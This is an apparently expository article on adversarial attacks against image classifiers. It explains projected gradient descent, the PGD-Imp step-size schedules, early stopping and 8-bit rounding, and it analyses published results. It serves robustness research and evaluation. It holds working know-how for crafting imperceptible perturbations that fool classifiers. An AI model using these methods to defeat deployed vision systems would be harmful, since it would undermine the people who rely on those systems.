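# Minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks: step sizes and early stopping in projected gradient descent

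## Perturbations, norms and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. The usual illustration is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier now assigns to a different class. A procedure that produces such inputs is an adversarial attack, and the difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, written $\delta$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the most widely used attacks, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that makes the classifier's answer worse, while keeping the total change under a preset limit. Any change under that limit is acceptable, so PGD usually changes the input more than it has to. *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines how close a PGD-style attack can come to the smallest change that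 works if it takes smaller steps and stops earlier.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Using a slow general-purpose optimiser, they found one close to every image they tried, on every network they studied. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this search with a single fast step and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for repeating that step many times, which is PGD, and trained networks on the resulting images. Under the strongest attacks they ran, their best networks still correctly labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 46% of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

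### Logits, margin and the size of a change

An image reaches a classifier as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network turns the list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1(x), z_2(x)$ and so on, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. For an input whose true class is $y$, the margin is the lead of the true class over its nearest rival:

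$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x).$$

The model classifies $x$ correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. When the margin is zero, $x$ lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

To call a perturbation small, one needs a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Four are in common use:

- $\ell_0$ counts how many input values changed at all.
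- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute changes.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) surveys attacks that use the $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. The natural unit for changes to an 8-bit image is one grey level, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that such files discard all finer detail, so a sensible classifier should ignore it too.

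The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by one grey level gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of about 0.004 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.52. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 in both norms. The second change is therefore smaller in $\ell_2$ but 255 times larger in $\ell_\infty$. A claim that one attack makes smaller changes than another is incomplete unless the norm is specified.

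### Two optimisation problems

There are two ways to turn "a small change that causes an error" into mathematics. A fixed-budget attack takes a limit $\varepsilon$, the budget, and looks for the most damaging perturbation that respects it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. The last condition keeps every pixel value in its legal range. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states the problem with both constraints.

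A minimum-norm attack swaps the roles of size and damage:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \text{ misclassified}, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is the older problem. Szegedy and colleagues posed it in $\ell_2$ and required the classifier to output a particular wrong label. This requirement is hard to optimise directly because it is either met or not, which leaves no gradient to follow. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weight that gave the closest adversarial example. This method would be exact if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation. Later minimum-norm algorithms search differently.

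If the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on some input has norm $r$, then a fixed-budget attack can succeed on that input with any budget above $r$ and with none below it. But when the budget is well above $r$, the most damaging perturbation within it is different from the smallest successful one. This difference causes most of the trouble with using PGD to find small perturbations.

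Both problems have an untargeted form, where any wrong label counts, and a targeted form, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and pushes the loss for that label down. The targeted form can never have a smaller solution, because any perturbation that produces the chosen wrong label also solves the untargeted form. In a white-box attack, such as PGD, the attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients, which describe how the loss responds to a tiny change in each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that estimating one gradient from outputs alone, for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, takes 120,001 calls to the model. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass give the exact gradient.

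### From a single sign step to PGD

Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear, $L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Suppose the budget is $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_\infty$. Each value may then move by up to $\varepsilon$ whatever the others do, and value $i$ adds $g_i\delta_i$ to the loss. The best choice is to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$, upward where $g_i$ is positive and downward where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

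$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

In the linear approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, a sum over all $d$ values. This sum grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why imperceptible changes can have large effects. In their experiments on MNIST, a single step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error of a simple linear (softmax) classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

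One step trusts the gradient at $x$ for the whole journey, and on a curved loss the gradient soon goes stale. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes it each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big( x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y)\big) \Big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, and $\nabla_{x_t} L$ is the gradient of the loss at that image. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each value ($+1$ or $-1$, and 0 where the gradient is exactly zero), and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. In $\ell_\infty$, this means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of where it started; implementations also clip to the range from 0 to 1. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen label and the plus sign with a minus.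 The method is called "descent" although the loss goes up, because it amounts to descending on the negative of the loss.

The starting point $x_0$ is either the original image or a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues preferred random starts, and for several images they ran PGD from 100,000 of them. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would hardly do better. But a random start is a poor choice when the goal is a small perturbation. With thousands of input values, at least one almost certainly starts close to $\varepsilon$ away from its original, so the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ norm is nearly $\varepsilon$ before the first step. The $\ell_2$ norm of a uniformly random start is already about 58% of the largest that the budget allows.

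### The distance to a flat boundary

How small could the perturbation be? For a linear classifier the answer is exact. Let the margin be $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, so that its gradient is $w$ everywhere. The attacker has to bring the margin down to zero, and the most that a perturbation of norm 1 can take off is the dual norm of $w$, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of $|w \cdot u|$ over all $u$ with $\|u\| \le 1$. The distance is then the margin divided by that rate:

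$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $p$ is the norm that measures the perturbation. The norm $\ell_2$ is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are each other's. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove the formula for every $p$ from 1 to infinity.

Take two input values, a gradient $w = (3, 4)$ and a margin of 10, and ignore the pixel range. In $\ell_2$ the distance is $10/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 2$. In $\ell_\infty$ it is $10/(3+4) = 10/7$, about 1.43, and in $\ell_1$ it is $10/\max(3,4) = 2.5$. Each distance belongs to a different perturbation:

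| Perturbation that just reaches the boundary | $\ell_1$ norm | $\ell_2$ norm | $\ell_\infty$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1.2, -1.6)$, along the gradient | 2.80 | **2.00** | 1.60 |
| $(-1.43, -1.43)$, a sign step | 2.86 | 2.02 | **1.43** |
| $(0, -2.5)$, the steepest value only | **2.50** | 2.50 | 2.50 |

All three perturbations reduce the margin by exactly 10, and each is the smallest in only one column. The middle row matters most for PGD because a sign step is the best direction in $\ell_\infty$ but only a decent one in $\ell_2$. Here its $\ell_2$ norm is 1% larger than necessary. In high dimension, a limit derived by Franceschi and colleagues implies an excess of about 25% for a gradient pointing in a random direction. If nearly all of the gradient is in a few input values, the excess can be many times larger, because the sign step changes the useless values as much as the useful ones.

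Deep networks have curved boundaries, so no such closed formula exists for them. Franceschi and colleagues argue that the boundary is often close to flat near a natural image, so the gradient at the nearest boundary point can replace $w$. Part of their evidence is a set of two-dimensional slices through one network's boundary along random directions. An attack doesn't move in random directions, so the linear distance is probably more useful as a guide to how the quantities relate than as a prediction for any particular image.

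### Success rate and robust accuracy

An attack's success rate over a dataset is the share of attacked inputs on which it causes the intended error. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still labels correctly after an attack within a given budget. The two percentages can have different denominators. If a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an untargeted attack on those 800 fools it on 600, the success rate is 600/800, or 75%, and the robust accuracy is 200/1,000, or 20%.

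Robust accuracy means little without its perturbation budget, so Gupta and colleagues run PGD at a series of increasing budgets and plot the error rate at each. Measured robust accuracy also depends on the quality of the attack. The quantity of interest is the probability that *some* perturbation within the budget causes an error, which Zhao (2026) calls robust risk in *From Approximation to Emergence*. An attack counts only the errors it finds, so a badly tuned one misses some and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Similarly, a successful perturbation of norm 2 shows that the decision boundary is at most 2 away, but the boundary may be nearer.

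### Why plain PGD overshoots

PGD can succeed on every input and still produce perturbations much larger than necessary. In the linear example, suppose the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 3, the step size is 0.5 and PGD starts from the original input. Every sign step reduces the margin by $0.5 \times (3+4) = 3.5$, from 10 to 6.5, to 3, and then to $-0.5$. The classifier errs after the third step, at an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1.5, only slightly more than the 1.43 needed. PGD continues for three more steps, which bring the margin to $-11$ and the norm to 3, and from then on the projection undoes every further step. The final perturbation is 2.1 times as large as necessary.

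The loss passes smoothly through the point where the label changes. With two classes, cross-entropy equals $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. It is nearly zero at a margin of 10, about 0.69 at the boundary and about 11 at a margin of $-11$. The curve is steeper beyond the boundary than before it. Even if it flattened, the steps would stay the same length until the gradient was exactly zero, because the sign function discards the gradient's magnitude.

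On a real network, the signs flip from step to step for some pixels, and not every value ends up at the edge of the ball, but the perturbation is still considerably larger than necessary. Li and colleagues tested plain PGD on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with a budget of two grey levels and 100 steps, and measured an average $\ell_2$ norm of 2.44. Adding their rule for stopping once the attack succeeds reduced the average by about a third, to 1.60, and both versions fooled the classifier on every image.

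Mądry and colleagues trained networks on the worst perturbation within the budget, and a point deep inside the wrong class suits that purpose. It is a problem when someone takes the size of PGD's perturbation as the distance to the boundary. One possible fix is to change the loss. Mucsányi and colleagues give a targeted loss, based on the difference between logits, that becomes constant once the target class leads by a set margin. With a margin of zero, the gradient vanishes once the input has crossed the boundary, and the steps stop. But the last step before crossing still has its full length, so it can overshoot the boundary. In the linear example, a step size of 1 would first cross at a norm of 2, compared with 1.5 for a step size of 0.5 and 1.45 for 0.05.

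## Step sizes set in advance

Smaller steps overshoot the boundary by less. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran an early iterated sign attack with steps of one grey level. They took $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, enough for a value to reach the edge of the ball, which is the set of images within the budget $\varepsilon$. For a budget of eight grey levels, that makes ten steps, which could carry a value two levels past the edge, so the attack has to clip it back. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) instead gives each of $T$ steps size $\varepsilon/T$, so no value can leave the ball and this clipping is unnecessary.

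PGD-Imp generalises that rule by allowing unequal steps that still add up to $\varepsilon$. A rule like this, fixed before the attack starts, is called a step-size schedule.

### How PGD-Imp divides the budget

Li and colleagues first choose a coefficient $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1 for each step. The coefficients set the shape of the schedule, and a single factor $\beta$ then scales them to fit the budget:

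$$\alpha_t = \eta_t\,\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \eta_s}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t = \varepsilon.$$

The update is a sign step with $\alpha_t$ in place of PGD's fixed $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha_t \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y)\big).$$

The published equations omit the gradient symbol. Read literally, they would move every value in the same direction, because cross-entropy is a single positive number.

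PGD's projection onto the ball is omitted here because the total change to any value is a sum of terms $\pm\alpha_t$ and cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. An implementation still has to keep pixel values between 0 and 255. PGD's random start is also omitted, since it would use up some of the budget before the first step. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) likewise explains that PGD needs clipping because it starts at a random point and nothing limits its step size.

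In their main experiments Li and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 8$ grey levels, $T = 100$ and coefficients that rise in a straight line, $\eta_t = t/100$. The coefficients add up to 50.5, so $\beta = 8/50.5 \approx 0.158$. A value whose gradient sign never changes has moved, after $k$ steps,

$$S_k = \varepsilon\,\frac{k(k+1)}{T(T+1)} = 8 \cdot \frac{k(k+1)}{10{,}100} \ \text{grey levels}.$$

| Step | Size of this step (grey levels) | Total movement so far (grey levels) |
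|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.51 |
| 34 | 0.054 | 0.94 |
| 44 | 0.070 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.158 | 8.00 |

Saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds away changes of less than half a level, so the first 24 steps cannot change the saved image. From step 25 to step 43, a saved value can differ from the original by at most one level, and it can differ by two only from step 44. PGD-Imp tests the rounded image and stops once the classifier gets it wrong. On ResNet-50 this took 34.2 steps on average, which fits the average $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.004, or one grey level, that Li and colleagues report. A typical run uses less than an eighth of its budget, so $\varepsilon$ mainly sets the length of the steps.

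### Rising, constant and falling steps

To see how much a schedule's shape matters, Li and colleagues ran five schedules on ResNet-50 with the same budget, $T$ and stopping rule. All five fooled the classifier on every image. The last two columns below follow from the schedule formulas, assuming a half-cosine curve for the two cosine schedules.

| Schedule | Average steps | $\ell_2$ norm | Possible movement by then (grey levels) | Step size by then (grey levels) |
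|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rising | 34.2 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.054 |
| Cosine, rising | 42.0 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.060 |
| Constant | 31.9 | 0.96 | 2.55 | 0.080 |
| Linear, falling | 34.4 | 1.03 | 4.5 | 0.106 |
| Cosine, falling | 34.4 | 1.03 | 4.9 | 0.120 |

In Li and colleagues' explanation of the order, small early steps establish the direction, larger steps then follow it, and the stopping rule prevents waste at the end. An early mistake would also matter less with rising steps. If the gradient sign for some value is wrong for the first ten steps, the value moves 0.09 grey levels the wrong way under the linear rising schedule, 0.8 under the constant schedule, and 1.5 under the linear falling schedule.

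But rising schedules may do better simply because their steps are still short when the image reaches the boundary, so they overshoot less. This explanation fits the results equally well. Ranking the schedules by $\ell_2$ norm gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the step sizes in the last column. A constant schedule with steps of 0.054 levels ($T = 148$) would help to separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

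Whichever explanation is right, the schedule's shape makes little difference. Constant steps, which follow the $\varepsilon/T$ rule of 2017, give an average $\ell_2$ norm only 8% above the best schedule's 0.89. Plain PGD averaged 2.44 on the same network, so constant small steps and the stopping rule together achieve about 95% of the reduction from 2.44 to 0.89. The PGD figure is for a budget of two grey levels. With a budget of eight, PGD would probably have ended farther from the original image, which would make that percentage higher.

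Sign flips must have cancelled most of the movement in the constant runs. At 0.08 levels per step, 31.9 steps allow an average movement of 2.55 levels. Without any sign flips, the $\ell_2$ norm would have been about 3.9 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that fits the published figures. The measured norm is a quarter of that. The linear rising schedule wasted less movement. Its norm of 0.89 matches a perturbation that changes about a third of the values by one level and leaves the rest unchanged.

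The unequal division of the budget has precedents, although Li and colleagues describe it as something earlier attacks had overlooked. Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020) had already used rising steps that sum to $\varepsilon$ in *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*. With their budget of 16 grey levels and ten steps, the steps grow from about 0.9 to 1.9 levels. They wanted the attack to transfer, meaning to fool classifiers other than the one that supplied the gradients. Adding the rising schedule to an otherwise finished attack raised its average success against six defended classifiers from 86.5% to 88.0%. It also made the perturbation slightly larger, increasing the mean absolute change from 7.82 to 8.11 grey levels.

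This seems to conflict with PGD-Imp, whose schedule lowered the $\ell_2$ norm even without early stopping, but the two methods modified different baselines. The attack that Zou and colleagues modified already had steps of $\varepsilon/T$, so the rising schedule changed only how the total movement of $\varepsilon$ was divided among the steps. Li and colleagues started from PGD with whole-number step sizes, which could move a value back and forth across the ball many times over 100 steps. Their schedule also capped the total movement at $\varepsilon$, and this cap is probably what shrank the perturbation.

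Results on transfer don't consistently favour rising steps either. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, tried four falling schedules, also scaled to sum to $\varepsilon$, on the theory that gradients close to the original image transfer best. The best shape varied from attack to attack. For the basic iterated sign attack, the best of the four raised the average success rate from 36.1% to 38.4%. For another attack, an exponentially falling schedule lowered the rate from 60.2% to 52.1%.

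### More steps and other budgets

Li and colleagues also varied $T$ and $\varepsilon$ with the linear rising schedule on ResNet-50. They report the size of the change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in decibels that grows as the perturbation shrinks:

$$\text{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10} \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

In most settings the PSNR stayed at 53 decibels or more and the success rate at 99% or more. Results dropped slightly at $T = 10$. With $T$ of at least 8,000 and a budget of two or four grey levels, the PSNR reached about 56 decibels and the success rate about 100%. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, 53 decibels corresponds to a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.87, and 56 decibels to one of 0.61.

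Much finer steps can therefore reduce the norm by roughly another 30%, but they require far more computation. With a budget of two grey levels and $T = 8{,}000$, no value can move half a level before about step 4,000, so rounding undoes every change until then. By that point the attack has computed thousands of gradients for one image, whereas the standard setting needs 34.

The tolerance for different settings follows partly from the formula. Under the linear schedule the step size is

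$$\alpha_t = \frac{2\varepsilon t}{T(T+1)},$$

so $\varepsilon$ and $T$ affect the steps only through the ratio $\varepsilon / (T(T+1))$. A run with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $T = 100$ takes practically the same steps as one with $\varepsilon = 2$ and $T = 50$, until the smaller budget runs out at step 50. As long as the attack succeeds before then, the two settings are nearly interchangeable, and what looks like two parameters is really one: how finely the attack moves.

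The formula also implies that moving a value by $s$ grey levels takes about $T\sqrt{s/\varepsilon}$ steps. This matches Li and colleagues' finding that the step count grows in proportion to $T$ and shrinks as the budget grows. If $s$ stayed the same, cutting the budget from eight levels to two would double the count from 34 to 68. The measured average was 56.3 steps, in which a value could have moved at most 0.63 levels, compared with 0.94 under the larger budget. The finer steps apparently reached the boundary with less movement.

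### What sign steps cost in $\ell_2$

Li and colleagues use the $\ell_2$ norm as a main measure of PGD-Imp's perturbations, although sign steps suit $\ell_\infty$ better. On a linear model the cost follows from the distance formula for a flat boundary. Let $m$ be the margin and $g$ its gradient. A sign perturbation that just reaches the boundary moves every value by $m/\|g\|_1$, so its $\ell_2$ norm is $m\sqrt{d}/\|g\|_1$. The smallest possible $\ell_2$ norm is $m/\|g\|_2$, and the ratio of the two is

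$$\frac{m\sqrt{d}/\|g\|_1}{m/\|g\|_2} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The ratio is 1 when all entries of the gradient have equal magnitude and $\sqrt{d}$ when only one entry is nonzero. For a gradient with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation $\sigma$, $\|g\|_2$ is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and $\|g\|_1$ is close to $\sigma d\sqrt{2/\pi}$. This gives a ratio of $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25, the same 25% excess that the limit of Franceschi and colleagues implies. If only a tenth of the entries are nonzero and they have equal magnitude, the ratio is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

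On a linear model, no schedule can reduce this excess, because the gradient signs never change and steps of any size add up to a multiple of the same sign vector. On a real network, the sign of a gradient entry near zero tends to flip, so the steps partly cancel, and rounding removes what remains if it is below half a level. This is presumably how PGD-Imp leaves so many values unchanged. The ratio of 1.25 is therefore not an estimate of PGD-Imp's excess on ResNet-50, which could be higher or lower.

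Some experimental evidence suggests that the sign function inflates perturbations. Zou and colleagues replaced it with the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to $\pm 1$ for large inputs but leaves small ones almost unchanged. The mean absolute change fell from 10.46 grey levels to 9.14, while the success rate rose slightly, from 82.0% to 82.4%. For $\ell_2$, an attacker can also step along the gradient itself, which is the shortest route on a linear model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking PGD Attack* that raw gradients work well in $\ell_2$ attacks, even though sign steps usually beat them in $\ell_\infty$.

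PGD-Imp can hardly reduce the $\ell_\infty$ size of its perturbations on these images any further, because an 8-bit file cannot store a change smaller than one grey level.

### What a failed run leaves unexplored

The cap on total movement helps when the boundary is close but hurts when it is far away, because a value reaches the edge of the ball only if its gradient sign is the same at all $T$ steps. If steps adding up to $w$ grey levels go the other way, the value's net change is $\varepsilon - 2w$.

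If the sign for some value is wrong for the first 50 steps and correct for the last 50, the schedule with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $T = 100$ moves the value 2.02 levels in the wrong direction and then 5.98 levels back. The value ends 3.96 levels from the original, about half of what the budget allows. PGD with steps of one grey level moves the value to the wrong edge in eight steps and keeps it there until the sign changes. It then needs 16 of the remaining 50 steps to reach the correct edge, eight levels from the original.

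PGD does push perturbation values to the edge of the budget when the classifier has been trained to resist attacks. Yang and colleagues ran it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of eight grey levels, after tuning the step size between a fifth of the budget and twice the budget. After seven steps, 86.9% of the values were at the edge. By comparison, the largest step in PGD-Imp's standard schedule is 2% of the budget.

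Schedules designed for testing such classifiers allow even more total movement. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two of them, each with 100 steps. GAMA-PGD starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole ball, and cuts them tenfold at step 60 and again at step 85. The possible movement adds up to about $125\varepsilon$. The MD attack twice lowers its step size from $2\varepsilon$ to zero along a cosine curve, for a total of about $100\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for PGD-Imp. Auto-PGD also starts at $2\varepsilon$, according to *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), but it halves the step at times determined during the run.

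These schedules reduce the step size over time because long steps help the attack search but make it harder to converge. Sign steps don't shrink with the gradient, so an attack with a fixed step size jumps back and forth across the point of highest loss. Tao and colleagues point out that sign-based methods can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. The evaluation in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) used a different update rule, the Adam optimiser, and cut the step size tenfold twice over 200 iterations. The smaller steps helped most where a defence obscured the gradient.

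An attack can be strong even if some values don't reach the edge, though. Yang and colleagues also tested their own method, which uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. It lets a running total leave the ball and clips it only to compute the next gradient and the final image. Only 70.6% of its values ended at the edge, yet it lowered the network's robust accuracy to 42.88%, slightly further than PGD's 43.19%. PGD-Imp is limited because it cannot reach the edge after a change of direction, even where that would help.

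This matters only when an attack fails. A misclassified image within the budget is valid evidence whichever method produced it, and on the four standard classifiers that Li and colleagues attacked, the success rate was 99.9% or 100%. They report no tests on an adversarially trained network. On such a network, the smallest successful perturbation may be close to $\varepsilon$, and PGD-Imp could find it only if the important signs stayed the same from almost the first step to the last. Restarting PGD-Imp would not help, because it always starts from the original image and would repeat the same run, whereas the 2019 evaluation used 20 random starts per image. Even for ordinary PGD, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that an accurate estimate of robustness may take thousands of iterations. Surviving 100 steps of PGD-Imp is therefore weaker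 evidence of robustness than surviving a well-tuned PGD run with the same budget.

Continuing a failed run is not simple either. Tao and colleagues observe that when the step size depends on the total number of steps, an attacker cannot change that number during a run. With PGD-Imp, a run with $T = 100$ has used its whole perturbation budget by step 100, and a larger $T$ changes every step size, including the first. One way around this is to let the step sizes sum to several times the budget and clip to the ball after each step. This restores PGD's ability to move farther in total than the budget, but it also brings back the projection that PGD-Imp had removed.

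## Stopping when the classifier first errs

Most successful PGD-Imp runs end long before step $T$, because the attack halts as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong. Li and colleagues call this rule adaptive early stop. After every sign step, the attack does the following:

1. It rounds each value of the altered image to a whole grey level, as an 8-bit file would.
2. It compares the rounded image with the original. If no value differs by at least one level, it skips the test and takes the next step.
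3. Otherwise it runs the classifier on the rounded image. An untargeted attack stops if the predicted label differs from the true one. A targeted attack stops if the predicted label is the chosen one.

The output is the rounded image from the last step, whether or not the attack succeeded.

Only the test uses the rounded copy. The next step starts from the unrounded image, so changes smaller than one grey level can build up. The largest step in the standard schedule is 0.158 grey levels, so if each step started from the rounded copy, rounding would undo every step and the image would never change.

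For a given sequence of images, stopping at the first one the classifier mislabels can raise the success rate and never lowers it. Stopping there returns the mislabeled image, whereas a run of fixed length usually continues and returns its last image, which the classifier may label correctly.

Stopping also saves computation. Li and colleagues remove each image from its batch once the attack on it has succeeded. On ResNet-50 this takes an average of 34.2 steps, so 1,000 images need about 34,200 gradients instead of 100,000. Testing for success adds roughly ten forward passes per image, because the rounded image being tested differs from the one used to compute the gradient. In PGD with whole-level steps the two images are the same, so the test needs almost no extra computation. The rule in *Stop Walking in Circles!* instead saves computation by ending runs whose steps have begun to repeat.

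If the classifier gets an image wrong before any attack, that image meets the stopping rule as soon as one value changes, and so counts as a success with a very small perturbation. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 images but do not state whether they first removed the ones that each network already mislabelled. If they kept these images, the published average norms are somewhat too low.

### What rounding removes

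With the standard budget of eight grey levels, no change survives rounding before step 25. For other budgets, still with $T = 100$, the earliest possible step is the first $k$ for which

$$k(k+1) \ge \frac{5{,}050}{\varepsilon},$$

which is step 50 for a budget of two. These numbers are arithmetic from the schedule, but they fit the average stopping points that Li and colleagues measured on ResNet-50, which were 34.2 and 56.3 steps. In both cases the typical run ended within ten steps of the earliest point at which it could have succeeded.

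On WideResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50, the attack took 26.98 steps on average, only about two more than the minimum. The network must have misclassified most images almost as soon as the changes were large enough to survive rounding. The unrounded images may have crossed the decision boundary even earlier, but the attack never tests them.

The same arithmetic explains why the reported $\ell_\infty$ norm is one grey level on all four networks. The attack never tests an image identical to the original, and no pixel value can differ from the original by two levels before step 44, so every untargeted run that stops earlier has a norm of exactly one level. Li and colleagues describe this as the average change per pixel, but it is the maximum.

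Targeted runs move further from the original image because they stop only when the classifier outputs the chosen label. Li and colleagues targeted the label to which ResNet-50 assigned the lowest probability, using a different set of 1,000 images. The perturbations had an average $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.01, or two to three levels, and an average $\ell_2$ norm of 1.42. Since a two-level change is impossible before step 44, most of these runs must have lasted at least that long.

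The average of 67.63 steps that Li and colleagues report for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, doesn't fit their other figures. They give an $\ell_\infty$ norm of one level, but a value can move 3.6 levels by step 67, so sign flips would have had to keep the change in practically all of the 150,528 values below 1.5 levels. The running time is also suspiciously short for that many steps. PGD-Imp took 0.27 times as long per step as SSAH, a rival attack run on the same machine, compared with 0.67 to 1.0 times as long on the other three networks. A misprint for a number in the twenties would explain both discrepancies.

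Rounding also affects which values change. By step 34 a value can have moved a total of 0.94 levels, and rounding keeps the change only if the net movement is at least 0.5. At most 0.22 levels of the movement, a little under a quarter, can therefore have been opposite to its net change. Values that meet this condition end one full level from the original, and all others return to their original values. The changes that rounding removes probably contributed less to the error, which may partly explain why PGD-Imp's $\ell_2$ norms are so low.

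If an attack tests only the unrounded image, its adversarial example may no longer fool the classifier once the image is rounded and saved. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 published attack and verification tools with their default settings and found that 14 produced some adversarial examples that no longer worked as 8-bit images. The table gives four results, each on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

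| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign attack with whole-level steps | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS, the optimiser-based search for small perturbations | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to a flat approximation of the boundary | 100% | 23% |
| C&W, which minimises $\ell_2$ size together with a loss | 100% | 10% |

The attacked networks differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks. But a calculation shows how such losses can arise. If an attack changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by just under half a level, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.76, and rounding removes it entirely. A minimum-norm attack that ignores rounding can therefore produce an image whose perturbation norm is below PGD-Imp's 0.89 but which can't be stored in an 8-bit file.

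The 10% for C&W comes from the default tool rather than the full method. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced the attack, counts a success only after rounding. If rounding undoes the error, the full method changes one pixel value at a time, searching among images with whole-number values for one that the classifier gets wrong. This repair never failed in the paper's experiments. When Bu and colleagues tested a version with the repair step on handwritten digits, far more examples survived rounding, without larger perturbations. PGD-Imp doesn't need this repair because it returns the same image it tests.

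### What stopping adds to small steps

Li and colleagues separated the effect of the stopping rule from that of the schedule on ResNet-50, with a budget of two grey levels.

| Attack | Average steps | Success rate | $\ell_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 100% | 2.53 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 100% | 2.44 |
| PGD with the rising schedule | 100 | 99.9% | 1.75 |
| PGD with stopping | 9.9 | 100% | 1.60 |
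| PGD-Imp (both) | 56.3 | 99.9% | 0.86 |

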